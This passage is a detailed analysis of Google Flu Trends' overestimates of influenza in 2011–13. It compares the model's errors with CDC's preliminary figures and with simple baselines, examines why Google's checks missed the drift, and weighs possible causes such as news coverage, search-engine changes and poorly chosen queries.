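All these comparisons use CDC's revised figures. Kandula and Shaman object that nobody had those figures at the time. A health official in January 2013 could look at GFT's estimate or at CDC's first figure, which was also partly wrong, so the useful measure is how much worse GFT was than that first figure.

CDC's *2012-2013 Influenza Season Week 52 ending December 29, 2012* reported 5.6% for Christmas week. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Flu season in full swing* (2013) reported a first figure of 4.3% for the following week. The first figures for the next two weeks were 4.6%, in CDC's *2012-2013 Influenza Season Week 2 ending January 12, 2013* (2013), and 4.3%, in CDC's *FluView* (2013). The table compares these with the later figures that Copeland and colleagues used.

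| Week starting | CDC's first figure, % | CDC's later figure, % | Error of first figure, points | Error of GFT, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 5.6 | 6.07 | −0.47 | +1.83 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.3 | 4.65 | −0.35 | +3.97 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.6 | 4.33 | +0.27 | +5.78 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.3 | 4.52 | −0.22 | +6.04 |

CDC's first figures were off by about a third of a point on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while GFT's estimates were always too high, by an average of 4.4 points. The last row also confirms that the 6.3-point gap Winstein found for that week later shrank to 6.04 because CDC revised its figure.

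Kandula and Shaman made the same comparison for six seasons, from 2009–10 to 2014–15, pooling the national series with those of the ten federal health regions. Excluding 2012–13, GFT's mean squared error was 0.364 and that of CDC's first figures was 0.143, a ratio of about 2.5. Squaring exaggerates the difference, and taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.60 and 0.38 percentage points, a ratio of 1.6. GFT's average proportional error was 1.8 times that of the first figures. Kandula and Shaman conclude that GFT's errors were less substantial than earlier studies had reported and that its bad reputation is probably undeserved.

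This correction is reasonable for ordinary seasons, but it does not account for 2012–13, when GFT's mean squared error was 5.847, about 33 times the 0.175 for CDC's first figures. Those first figures were about as accurate that winter as in other years, so someone who relied on them would have had no comparable problem. A minority of very bad weeks produced most of GFT's average squared error. In three-quarters of the weekly estimates, the squared error was below 2.66, equivalent to an error of about 1.6 points.

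The ratio also varied widely by place. For the national series, GFT's squared error was 4.5 times that of CDC's first figures, perhaps because late reports from different regions partly cancel out in the national figure. In the south-eastern states it was 7.6 times as large. In the region covering Arizona, California, Hawaii and Nevada, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.695 and 0.681. They were close because CDC's first figures for those states needed large revisions. GFT's error there was its second largest in any region.

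Kandula and Shaman's figures are squared errors in percentage points, so they also depend on how much flu there was. By this measure GFT did better in 2011–12 (0.353) than in 2010–11 (0.545), although its proportional error at national level had almost doubled. The figures are therefore a poor guide to when the model began to drift, though a good one to how far off an estimate was likely to be.

The comparison is unfair to GFT in one respect, because GFT's estimates were ready six days before CDC's first figures. It is fairer to compare GFT with a forecast made from the official figures already available. Kandula and Shaman produced one with a standard time-series model, which predicted each week's ILI from CDC's figures up to the week before. Outside 2012–13, GFT's mean squared error was 0.382, about 27% higher than the forecast's 0.301, even though the forecast used no search data. In 2014–15,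 GFT was more accurate than the forecast, with an error of 0.342 against 0.420. In 2012–13, GFT's error was 5.753 and the forecast's was 0.431.

### After the 2013 revision

Google introduced a new model in the autumn of 2013, and Lazer and colleagues checked it after it had run for most of a season. Its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks (74%), compared with 93% of weeks for the old model over the previous two years. Its mean absolute error was 0.211 points. At the peak of the season, its estimates were still about 30% too high.

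The estimates did improve, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new model. Lazer and colleagues had estimates from both models for six weeks in the late summer of 2013, and the new ones were 12.4% lower on average. The same reduction would have lowered the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 from 10.56% to 9.25%, still twice the official figure. Six weeks with little flu may be a poor guide to how the new model would behave in an epidemic. Lazer and colleagues leave open whether Google had captured the relation between searches and illness better or had only lowered the estimates.

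The errors were still autocorrelated nationally and in nine of the ten regions, and the largest again came near the peak of the season. A model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.233 over the same period, slightly worse than GFT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only thirty weeks of data, the test could detect only a large difference, so this result doesn't show that the two were equally good. However, Yang and colleagues also found little difference between GFT and a simple baseline over the whole season, when GFT's root mean square error was 0.99 times that of repeating the previous week's number.

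Inconsistencies in Google's published data made it hard for outsiders to compare the models over earlier seasons. A file of past estimates labelled as coming from the 2009 model listed 1.458% for 20 September 2009, while the main download page listed 4.254% and CDC reported 4.2158%. Lazer and colleagues used an old copy of the site in the Internet Archive to establish that the file held the original 2008 model's results. They could not explain a similar discrepancy in the file for the 2013 model, 0.328% against 1.405% for 6 October 2013. An analyst who trusted the first file would have concluded that the 2009 model badly underestimated the pandemic's autumn wave, which it had in fact tracked closely.

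Kandula and Shaman found that the final model, which ran in 2014–15, was not markedly better than its predecessors. In Yang and colleagues' results, that season was GFT's best of the five, with an error 30% below that of a naive baseline that reuses last week's figure. The two findings are compatible because GFT's own error hardly changed, falling from 0.35 to 0.33 points, while the baseline's rose from 0.35 to 0.47. ILI changed more from week to week that winter, which made last week's figure a worse guide to the present and an estimate from current searches more useful.

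## Why the checks in place missed it

On 9 January 2013, a Google spokeswoman told *Slate* that GFT still matched CDC's data about as well as it always had, apart from its miss in 2009 (Oremus, 2013, *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record*). By then, ILINet had supplied about 70 weekly figures since GFT's run of overestimates began in August 2011. For the latest week with both figures, GFT's estimate was 7.9% and CDC's was 5.6%.

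Copeland and colleagues write that Google evaluated the model after every season, so it presumably saw the overestimates of 2011–12 and judged them small enough to accept. It seems not to have recognized how large those errors were for a mild winter, and it had not planned for a rise in searching that lasted for months. The delay therefore arose partly because some measures could not reveal the error and partly because Google accepted an error it could see.

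### How the error came to light

On 11 January 2013, the CDC published a figure of 4.3% for a week in which GFT had estimated 8.6%. Keith Winstein, an MIT graduate student in computer science, pointed out that the gap was larger than ever before. In an interview for *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013), which the Boston radio station WBUR published on 15 January, he said it was too soon to tell whether Google was wrong or "just prescient".

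A medical officer in CDC's influenza division was also cautious, telling Oremus that he wouldn't be shocked if GFT turned out to be right. People expect a nowcast to run ahead of the official figures, so it may be the better guide when the two disagree. But GFT's 8.6% and CDC's 4.3% were for the same week. Late reports usually moved CDC's first figures by a fraction of a point, so they were very unlikely to close a gap of more than four points.

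CDC's data could still have been at fault, which was one of the questions Copeland and colleagues set out to answer. Evidence from France made this less likely. In a talk on 14 March, *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends*, Winstein (2013) showed that GFT had also overestimated flu-like illness there, by 72%. For GFT to be right, the American and French networks of doctors would both have had to undercount in the same winter.

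*Nature* had brought the error to wide attention on 13 February, in an article that described the miss as a temporary setback for a system that had otherwise performed remarkably well. Google declined to comment for the article. On 17 October, Olson and colleagues published the first detailed measurements, but they too described GFT as relatively accurate in the mild winters after the pandemic. Google gave its explanation in a blog post on 29 October, according to eWeek. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that GFT had also been far too high in 2011–12, but not until March 2014, more than two and a half years after the run of overestimates began.

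### Correlation rose as the error grew

Google used correlation both to choose GFT's queries and to test the original model. Olson and colleagues show how little use this measure was in 2012–13. They fitted a straight line relating GFT's weekly excess over baseline to the excess in the official figures. Nationally, GFT's excess rose by 1.91 percentage points for every one-point rise in the official excess, whereas a well-calibrated model's would have risen by about one point.

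One sentence in the paper reverses the two variables in this regression. That can't be the intended meaning, because if the official excess had risen by 1.91 points for each one-point rise in GFT's, GFT would have underestimated the epidemic.

The slopes for 2012–13 stand beside R², the square of the correlation, for that winter and the one before:

| | R², 2011–12 | R², 2012–13 | Slope, 2012–13 |
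|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.37 | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| New York City | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.63 |

In all three places, R² was higher in the winter of the worst errors than in the winter before. New York City had the steepest slope and its highest R² for any season in the study. In a large epidemic, both series climb steeply and fall again, and this shared movement dominates the correlation. Both are nearly flat in a mild winter, so small irregularities make up much of their movement. Someone monitoring R² for the Mid-Atlantic states would therefore have had more reason for concern in 2011–12 than in 2012–13, when the errors were worst.

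The national slope is lower than the 2.68 ratio between the two seasonal totals. GFT was presumably also too high in weeks when the official figures showed little or no excess, which raises its total without making the line steeper.

Google had fair warning of correlation's limits. Cook and colleagues themselves note that correlation largely measures whether two series move at the same time, and they report the root mean square error for that reason. In *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, Doornik (2010) calls correlation an inappropriate measure of forecasts. Doornik had found the original model's long run of underestimates in the spring of 2009 and told Google about it that summer.

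The use of correlation can't fully explain the miss, because Google also knew the size of its errors in percentage points. Those errors looked harmless in 2011–12 because there was so little flu. After the failure, Copeland and colleagues noted that GFT's peak estimate was more than twice the official figure, but they still gave earlier seasons' errors only in percentage points.

The GFT website presented the model's accuracy more favorably. In his March talk, Winstein showed the chart Google used to demonstrate that accuracy and pointed out that most of it covered weeks Google had used to fit the model. The chart left out the original model's live estimates from 2008–09. As Winstein understood it, Google considered an older version's results less relevant to the current model's performance. That is partly reasonable, but the omission hid the clearest example of how the method performed under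 conditions absent from its training data.

### Timing came before size

Google treated the timing of the flu season's start and peak as more important than its size, which made errors in size easier to tolerate. But the start can't be judged separately from the size, because it depends on when the estimates cross a threshold. If every estimate is double the true figure, the peak still falls in the right week, but the estimates cross the threshold too soon. GFT was 64% too high in the first week of 2012. With an error of that size, its estimate would pass 2.4%, CDC's national baseline for that winter, while the true figure was still below 1.5%.

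GFT showed the flu season starting eight weeks early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, by Olson and colleagues' criterion. If Google had applied a similar test in the summer of 2012, the model would have failed on timing, one of the two things that mattered most. But Google had not published a definition of a season's start. Its website showed flu activity on a scale from "minimal" to "intense", and Olson and colleagues found no numerical threshold for an epidemic in either version of the model.

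Without a definition of success, the same estimates could be considered successful. Winstein's March 2013 notes on Google's point of view include the claim that GFT had successfully predicted an early start to the season. The season did start early, but not nearly as early as GFT estimated.

The same notes describe GFT as an independent index for health authorities, not necessarily the most accurate one. A second source is useful even when it is rougher than the first. Lyn Finelli, who headed CDC's flu surveillance, told *Nature* that she looked at GFT "all the time" for signals that her own systems might have missed. But an operator that values disagreement between sources needs a way to tell useful disagreement from error. GFT's estimates were also hard to read as a separate index, because Google had fitted them to CDC's percentages and published them in the same units.

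### No baseline to beat

Ginsberg and colleagues, Cook and colleagues, and Copeland and colleagues all compare GFT's estimates with CDC's figures, but none asks whether a naive baseline would have come closer. A model can follow the official figures well and still add no information to them, since last week's ILI percentage usually predicts this week's well.

By 2010, other researchers had compared GFT with simple projections from earlier CDC figures. Goel and colleagues found that GFT was not much more accurate than a projection from the figures already available, which were typically about two weeks old. Doornik built two such projections. One used only past ILI percentages, from recent weeks and from the same time a year earlier, and the other added holidays and seasons. From October 2008 to early July 2009, the original GFT model had a root mean square error of 0.62 percentage points.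 Projecting two weeks ahead, Doornik's simpler model had an error of 0.46 points, and the model with holidays and seasons had an error of 0.41.

The revised GFT model did better in Doornik's tests. Its error over the same months was 0.38 points, and for nine weeks in the summer of 2009 it was less than half that of either projection. But Google had fitted the model to those nine weeks and to the spring of 2009, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do in live use.

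In live use, GFT did worse than the simple alternatives. In a comparison that ran to 2013, its mean absolute error was 0.486 points, against 0.311 for a model that used only the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. GFT's error was about 56% larger, a statistically significant difference.

An even simpler rule also beat GFT. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, used the first figure CDC published for each week as the estimate for the next week. Over 147 weeks from October 2010 to July 2013, the squared errors added up to 17.0 for this rule and 177.4 for GFT. These sums correspond to root-mean-square errors of 0.34 and 1.10 percentage points.

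The winter of 2012–13 dominates these sums because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Martin and colleagues also give a count that no single winter can dominate in the same way. Of the 29 weeks when ILI was above CDC's baseline for the season, GFT came within 10% of the final figure in two, and the previous week's figure did so in twelve.

A naive baseline that repeats last week's number will always be late for a turn in the epidemic. Google built GFT to give early warning, which may be why it did not take such a baseline seriously as a rival. Yet Doornik found that his projections adjusted better to an unexpected change than the original GFT did. When ILI jumped at the end of April 2009, they missed the jump but recovered within two weeks, once the new official figures came in. GFT's formula did not use those figures, and its estimates stayed too low until Google replaced the model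 in September.

### The lapsed annual update

At launch, Google said it intended to update the model every year as people's searching changed, according to a quotation in Winstein's slides. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that GFT models "are updated annually" and that Google would continue to do this. When their paper came out on 19 August 2011, two days before the run of overestimates began, the American model was almost two years old. Google had skipped the 2010 update and went on to skip those for 2011 and 2012, so researchers who relied on the paper would have misunderstood how the estimates were made.

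Copeland and colleagues explain that Google did not update the model because it "performed quite well on subsequent years". Google had given the same reason in January 2013, when WBUR reported that the company considered further annual updates unnecessary. But Stefansen, one of Copeland's co-authors, wrote in an October 2014 post that Google retrained the original model "just once per year". This can't be true of the American model between 2009 and 2013. He may have been describing the intended procedure, or the models for other countries.

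Google told Winstein that it preferred to leave a working model alone and to keep human influence on it to a minimum. There are reasons for this policy, since refitting can introduce new faults, and the 2009 revision had replaced most of the queries. But the policy depends on a reliable test of whether the model still works, and Google's test was an end-of-season review that gave little weight to the level of the estimates and apparently ignored proportional error.

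Winstein asked whether there had been any clues in the summer of 2012, when Google decided against retraining. At least two were available from public data: the doubling of the proportional error and the false start to the season in December 2011. This is the clearest case of an error that Google could see and chose to tolerate, although nobody outside the company had publicly objected.

Even a better test would have been run too late. Stefansen writes that Google let the model run through each season and evaluated it at the end, so a fault that appeared in the autumn could distort the estimates all winter. Google then took more than nine months after the January 2013 peak to release a new model, a delay that Martin and colleagues criticise in a system meant for early warning. John Brownstein, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had told *Nature* that models of this kind need recalibrating every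 year. Google's later tests indicate that a model retrained on data up to 2012 would still have produced estimates that were much too high that January, so the missed updates account for only part of the error.

### A detector for short surges

One safeguard did run during the season. Google had known since 2008 that news could prompt healthy people to search for flu, so it built what it called spike detectors. According to Copeland and colleagues, the software checked whether the latest counts of flu-related queries fell within the range expected from past variation, treated a sharp rise as "inorganic" and removed it from the model's input.

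Google designed the detectors around its experience that most surges from news coverage last three to seven days. In 2012–13, the volume of several flu-related queries was unusually high for the whole season. Google attributed this to news coverage, and the detectors did not allow for a surge that long.

Copeland and colleagues don't give the exact rule, but any rule that looks for sharp rises is likely to miss slow ones. If searches for a term grow by 3% a day, they double in about 24 days without any one day standing out. And if the rule's baseline comes from recent weeks, a surge that lasts long enough becomes part of the baseline.

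Google could not have solved this just by making the detectors look for longer surges. An influenza epidemic also raises flu searches for weeks, so a detector that removed every such rise would remove the epidemics GFT existed to find. A surge of a few days is easy to dismiss because epidemics don't rise and fall that quickly, but query counts alone can't show whether people searching during a two-month surge are ill or only worried. The weekly CDC figures could have helped distinguish the two, but neither the detectors nor the formula used them.

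The detectors may also have made Google too confident. According to Winstein's notes, the company still considered its method resilient to distortion by news coverage in March 2013. Published evaluations had done little to test that belief. Cook and colleagues had excluded the two weeks of most intense coverage in 2009 from their scores. This makes sense for measuring ordinary accuracy, but it discards the best available test of how news coverage affected the model's estimates.

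### The secret query list

Google kept the list of queries secret because traffic had jumped on the one query the *New York Times* printed at the launch. Copeland and colleagues expected that publishing the whole list would skew the model and make the service useless. Their concern was reasonable, since the formula could not distinguish a curious reader's search from a sick person's.

Olson and colleagues write that Google's secrecy about its search terms made it difficult to identify the reasons for GFT's poor performance or to recommend improvements. Lazer and colleagues go further and accuse Google of publishing misleading examples of its queries. The few examples in Google's papers did not seem closely related to GFT's estimates or CDC's data, and Google Correlate did not return them when outsiders tried to reproduce the list.

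Google's reason also didn't justify everything it withheld. Searches for a query can't distort a model that no longer uses it, so after Google retired the original model in September 2009, it needed to hold back only the 11 queries that the new model also used. It could have published the rest of the original list but did not. Lazer and colleagues make a similar point about the measure of news coverage behind the 2013 revision, which involved no private data. Google neither released the measure nor explained how it had collected it.

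Outsiders could still notice the error because GFT's current estimates and CDC's figures were both public, and Winstein needed only these. Secrecy was more of an obstacle to diagnosing the error, and poor record-keeping made the model's past estimates harder to check. Winstein reports that Google had removed the 2008–09 estimates from its site and declined to share them. Lazer and colleagues needed an archived copy of the site to identify the mislabelled file of past estimates.

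Lazer and colleagues also tried to ask Google about the discrepancies. The feedback form on the GFT site led to a notice that the company could not reply to feedback or support requests. The 2013 paper listed no corresponding author and referred questions to google.org, where they could not find anyone to contact.

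## What changed in the searches

GFT's error had two parts, which may have had different causes. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in summer as well as winter. After Christmas 2012, they jumped from 1.3 to 2.3 times the official figure in two weeks.

Copeland and colleagues at Google refitted the model to data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the five weeks around the 2012–13 peak. The refitted model's estimates averaged 7.2%, compared with 9.3% for the live model and 4.8% for CDC, so the newer data removed a little under half of the excess. Refitting can only correct for changes that have already affected the data, so that part of the error had probably built up before that winter. The rest was either new that winter or something a formula with one input could not capture.

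### News coverage

To explain the overestimate, Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that heavy news coverage of flu had led worried but healthy people to search for it. This would be concept drift with a latent cause, and it should be temporary. If they were right, the error should have grown and shrunk with the coverage and come mostly from phrases that a healthy person might type.

Around New Year, many news outlets ran stories about a flu epidemic, and New York State declared a public health emergency in January. GFT's error jumped in the same weeks.

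The best independent evidence comes from Twitter. *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) describes a system that ran throughout the season and separated tweets about having flu from tweets that only mentioned it. The count of tweets with flu keywords rose sharply after a CDC press release on 3 December, again around New Year, and again in April, when CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China. The count of tweets reporting an infection rose slightly or not at all. Over the season, the infection count correlated with CDC's figures at 0.93, and the keyword count at 0.75.

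GFT's input was closer to the keyword count. But correlation doesn't depend on a series' overall level, and Broniatowski and colleagues removed differences in level from their error comparison by scaling each series to sum to 1. Their results therefore show that news distorted the shape of the keyword curve, but not that it could keep searches far too high for months.

News can multiply health searches. Google (2015) reported that searches for Legionnaires' disease, a rare form of pneumonia, rose by more than 1,000% as outbreaks became known that summer, though very few of the people searching can have been ill.

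GFT would have needed a much smaller surge. The 2009 revision had made the model more exposed to news, because 72% of the new queries contained the word "flu", compared with 14% of the old ones. According to Cook and colleagues, these queries made up 38% of the revised model's volume. In the week of 13 January 2013, the odds of ILI implied by GFT's estimate were 2.5 times those implied by the official figure, up from 1.7 times a year earlier. If the older problem persisted, news had to account for a further factor of about 1.5. If the slope was 1 and only the queries containing "flu" responded, people would have had to make 2.3 times as many of those searches as that amount of illness normally prompted.

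Results from a model that Santillana and colleagues tested on past data also suggest that searches changed suddenly that winter. The model gave each of 100 queries its own coefficient and was refitted every week, using CDC figures that ended two weeks earlier. Refitting should have corrected for any drift that had built up since 2011, but the model still estimated the peak at 7.7%, compared with the official 6.1%. Two weeks later, when the data included this error, refitting lowered the weight of "flu incubation" and raised that of "flu symptoms". People who are afraid of catching flu have more reason to look up its incubation period than people who already have it, so the adjustment is consistent with a surge in searches by worried people.

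Lazer and colleagues call the evidence for the media explanation "tenuous". Their best argument is that GFT's proportional errors were already large in 2011–12, before the rise in coverage that Google's chart shows. News in the winter of 2012–13 can't have caused errors a year earlier, so it can explain at most the later half of the excess.

They also argue that the model made no large errors during bigger scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This is less convincing, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu winter and the first months of the pandemic. A query that rose with the news in those periods, and not with illness, would have matched ILI poorly, and the selection procedure would have tended to reject it.

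The revised model produced live estimates during the autumn wave of 2009, but public alarm had faded by then. *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* includes an index of American searches for "swine flu", scaled so that the highest week, which ended on 2 May 2009, is 100. In the autumn, the index never rose above 13, and searches for news about swine flu did not increase.

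The wording of searches may have mattered too. In 2009, worried people could search for "swine flu", a new name that was not on GFT's list. In 2012–13, the news was about ordinary flu, so worried people and sick people probably typed many of the same phrases.

The third objection is to Google's chart of news coverage against GFT's error. Its time axis starts in 2004, but Lazer and colleagues point out that the line for news seems to start only in 2010. The news line therefore leaves out both of the earlier scares and covers three winters, only one of which had a severe epidemic. Google also plotted absolute error. If a model overestimates by a constant proportion, its absolute error is larger in a severe epidemic, which also gets more news coverage. The two lines would then have peaked together even if news had no effect on searches.

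Google doesn't seem to have tested its hypothesis against any other. Copeland and colleagues write that the assumption led to an investigation of ways to insulate the model from media influence, which is a search for a remedy rather than a test of the hypothesis.

### Changes to the search engine

Lazer and colleagues think Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. They use the term "algorithm dynamics" for both the changes engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it.

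Suppose the results page for "flu" begins to suggest "flu treatment". When someone clicks on the suggestion, it counts as another search, so the same illness produces two searches instead of one. Suggestions can also steer people from their own wording towards a few standard phrases. GFT counted exact strings, so its input would rise if those phrases were on its list. This would again be concept drift, sudden if everyone gets the feature at once and gradual if people take it up slowly. The error should begin when the feature launches, continue in summer and not depend on news coverage.

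A lasting change of this kind fits the long run of overestimates better than news coverage does, but it doesn't fit the jump after Christmas 2012 unless Google happened to make another large change that week.

The particular changes that Lazer and colleagues name are less persuasive. One came in June 2011, two months before the run of overestimates began, and they say it recommended searches for treatments to people who looked up flu. Google's announcement of the change, *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011), gives examples such as Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and the cast of *Inception*, and none of its examples is about health. Google was also already offering related searches three years earlier, according to *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008).

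The new lists at first appeared only in English and only on google.com. GFT's estimates for France were also too high in 2012–13, but most French users would not have seen the lists unless Google had extended them by then.

The other change is more relevant to flu, because searches for specific symptoms were the largest topic in the revised model. Zeiger (2012), in *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, announced that people who searched for symptoms would often see a list of possibly related conditions, with links for refining the search. But the announcement is dated 13 February 2012, almost six months after the overestimates began and six weeks after the week in which GFT was 64% too high. The feature can't have started the overestimates, though it could have made them worse. Zeiger also noted that people who searched for symptoms often went on to search for a condition,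 so some clicks on the new links must have replaced searches that people would have typed.

Many other changes could have had an effect. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) lists 40 changes made that February, including a new data source that provided related searches for more queries. Google said in *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011) that it made roughly 500 improvements to search in a typical year, or about ten a week. Timing alone is weak evidence that any one change caused a model to fail, because a plausible change will precede almost any date on which the failure starts.

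Lazer and colleagues also used Google Correlate to compare the queries that best matched GFT's estimates with those that best matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked GFT's errors.

This evidence is correlational, and media coverage would produce much the same pattern. Someone alarmed by the news may well look up flu treatments or how to tell a cold from flu. GFT's input was also a sum of flu-related searches, so its errors would tend to rise with such searches whatever prompted them. To show that the search engine contributed, one would need evidence that these searches rose when Google introduced the feature, and rose more among people who saw it than among those who did not.

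The coefficients in Santillana and colleagues' model give some evidence against the idea that search suggestions inflated searches for treatments. If they had, the same number of those searches would have corresponded to less illness over time, and the weekly refitting should have reduced their weight. Instead, queries about treatment and complications, such as "expectorant", gained weight between 2009 and 2013, while expressions of concern, such as "is flu contagious", lost it. This fits better with the idea that worry inflated searches. However, many of the 100 queries rose and fell together, and the lasso, the method used to fit the model, tends to keep one of several similar queries and drop the rest. The query it keeps can change from week to week even if people search as before.

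The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because news can change what people search for, and the resulting surge in searches can lead engineers to change the results page. When searches for Legionnaires' disease surged in 2015, Google responded by putting information about the disease at the top of its results.

### Queries that never tracked flu

Some of GFT's queries may never have had a stable link to flu, and may have matched past flu data by coincidence or because they tracked another illness. A model built on such queries can fail even if the relation between flu and searching stays the same. An operator would still see a change in P(Y|X), because the query fraction no longer matches ILI as it did before. The proportional errors should be largest when flu diverges from the other things the queries track, as in a mild flu season with the usual amount of other winter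 illness.

The winter of 2011–12 was such a season, and the GFT model that Lampos and colleagues rebuilt badly overestimated flu. Its five most influential queries included "rsv", which supplied almost a quarter of the signal, as well as "benzonatate" (a cough medicine), "symptoms of pneumonia" and "upper respiratory infection". When the researchers instead used the elastic net, a method that selects and weights queries individually, it gave none of the five any weight, and the average error that season fell from 33.1% to 9.8%.

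This shows how the method could fail, but the live model may have failed for another reason. Google's 2009 model included almost no searches for related diseases, so "rsv" is very unlikely to have supplied a quarter of its volume. Searches for complications are a more plausible source of the same problem.

The rebuilt model's accuracy in 2012–13 complicates the media explanation. Lampos and colleagues refitted the model before each season, and its average error that season was 9.5%, the lowest of the five they tested. In the ten weeks with the most flu, the error was 16.1%. The same news was in circulation, and the model still had only one input. Yet Google's model, refitted to data up to 2012, was about 50% too high on average in the five weeks around the peak. The two refits used different query data and probably selected different queries. If news did drive up searches that winter, its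 effect on an estimate seems to have depended heavily on which queries the model used.

Cook and colleagues report that during the 2009 pandemic, searches for specific symptoms fell from 39% of the revised model's query volume to 20%, while names for influenza rose from 3% to 11% in the spring before falling to 8%. The total still tracked ILI well because some topics gained roughly what others lost. The model's good performance that autumn therefore did not show that individual queries had kept a stable relation to illness.

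### A different epidemic or different patients

Olson and colleagues suggest that GFT may have failed because the epidemics during its live use differed from those in its training data in timing, geography and the ages of the people affected. For example, if older people search less than parents of sick children, the same number of doctor visits will be accompanied by fewer searches when flu mainly affects older people. P(Y|X) then changes because the mix of patients has changed, even though each age group searches as before. The old relation may return with the next epidemic.

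This explains the spring of 2009 well, when flu came out of season and mostly affected the young, but it works less well for 2012–13. Olson and colleagues themselves describe that season as roughly comparable in intensity to 2003–04, which was in the training data, and H3N2 viruses caused both. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues report in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (2011) that the 2003–04 season also came early and drew increased media attention, as 2012–13 did. Patients' ages did differ, with many deaths among children in the earlier season and record hospital admissions of older people in the later one. But that difference should have reduced searches per visit and made the estimates too low.

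Concept drift can also occur when searches stay the same but the target changes. ILINet counts people who see a doctor, so its figures depend on how readily sick people do so. If fewer of them go, the ILI percentage falls, and a nowcast based on searches may then overestimate it even while tracking illness correctly.

The share of people with influenza-like illness (ILI) who see a doctor can change a lot within a year. Cook and colleagues cite figures of 61% for the first wave of the 2009 pandemic and 43% for the second. They describe these as shares of doctor visits, but they are more likely the shares of people with ILI who sought care, since ILI never exceeded 7.7% of visits. A model fitted when 61% of sick people saw a doctor would overestimate visits by about 40% once the share fell to 43%.

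A change in care-seeking could explain January 2013 only if the share of sick people who saw a doctor had fallen by almost half between Christmas and the second week of January. Alarming news should have raised that share. Emergency departments in New York City and doctors in France also recorded far less flu-like illness than GFT estimated. A change in care-seeking may have contributed to the smaller errors of 2011–12, but it is the least likely main cause of the larger ones.

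Kandula and Shaman mention other weaknesses of ILINet as a benchmark, including its passive data collection and its broad definition of illness. Ortiz and colleagues compared both systems with laboratory tests for the virus over five seasons from 2003 and found a correlation of 0.85 for ILINet and 0.72 for GFT. An analyst studying influenza itself therefore has to allow for drift between ILI and influenza as well as between searches and ILI.

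### Why outsiders could not tell

GFT published one number for each place and week. News, suggested searches, unrelated queries and a fall in doctor visits can all push that number above the official figure, and their effects multiply. If news raises searches to 1.5 times their usual level and suggestions raise them by a further factor of 1.7, the estimate is about 2.5 times what it should be. News alone would produce the same error if it multiplied searches by 2.5, and no analysis of the published series can distinguish the two cases.

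Counts for individual queries could have, because the explanations differ in which searches should rise, and when.

| Explanation | Searches that would be too high | When | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Phrases that healthy people also type | In weeks of heavy coverage | Comparing places with similar illness but different coverage |
| Search-engine changes | Phrases that Google suggests | From the launch of a feature, in all seasons | Withholding the feature from a random group of users |
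| Unrelated queries | Phrases about other illnesses or winter | When other illness is common and flu is not | Removing queries from the model one at a time |
| An unusual epidemic | Phrases typical of the groups affected | In that epidemic | Comparing searches and visits by age |
| Fewer sick people seeing a doctor | None | While the habit lasts | Asking sick people whether they searched and whether they saw a doctor |

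Lampos and colleagues ran the third of these tests on their rebuilt model, using Google's query data. Outsiders could have attempted the first if they had known the queries and had a measure of local news. The last can be done without search data, by surveying the same people over several seasons.

Only Google could have run an experiment to measure how its search features affected flu searches. It could have shown the list of possible conditions to a random half of users. Illness and news would have been the same in both halves on average, so a difference in the fraction of queries related to flu would have measured the feature's effect. Even without an experiment, a count of the searches that came from clicks on suggestions would have set an upper limit on how many searches the suggestions added.

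On the public evidence, the overestimates most likely had more than one cause. The estimates were already too high by 2011–12, before the news coverage of the winter of 2012–13, and either search-engine changes or badly chosen queries could have caused that earlier error. News coverage best explains the sudden increase after Christmas 2012, because the other possible causes don't explain why it happened in that fortnight.

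### The input is still changing

Researchers who estimate flu from searches today mostly use Google Trends, a public tool that reports a search term's popularity in a place over time, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its figures also change for reasons unrelated to illness or searching. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes Google made in 2011, 2016 and 2022 to how it collects the data or assigns searches to places. They cite a report that search volumes were higher after the January 2022 change, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

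GFT used Google's internal logs, which the 2011 change to Google Trends may not have affected. The change therefore may not explain GFT's overestimates, even though the timing suggests a link.

To protect users' privacy, Google Trends also reports a zero when too few people have searched for a term, so a zero can hide real searches. Djorno and colleagues collected data on several hundred flu-related terms per state, and the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the share of zeros roughly doubled between downloads made in February and April. The series goes back to 2004, so two more months of data could not have doubled the share, and Google must have replaced past figures with zeros. Djorno and colleagues suspect that Google updated its algorithm again.

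This change in the measuring instrument alters P(X), as covariate shift does, but it also makes the old formula wrong, because the same reported value now stands for a different number of searches. In Djorno and colleagues' tests, adding the raw search data to a forecast of flu hospital admissions made the forecast worse, but adding the data after cleaning it improved the forecast.

An operator can detect this kind of change without waiting for labels by comparing downloads of the same past weeks made on different days. Google Trends draws a fresh random sample each day, so the downloads will always differ a little. A large and lasting difference means that Google has changed how it produces the data, since the past searches themselves can't change.

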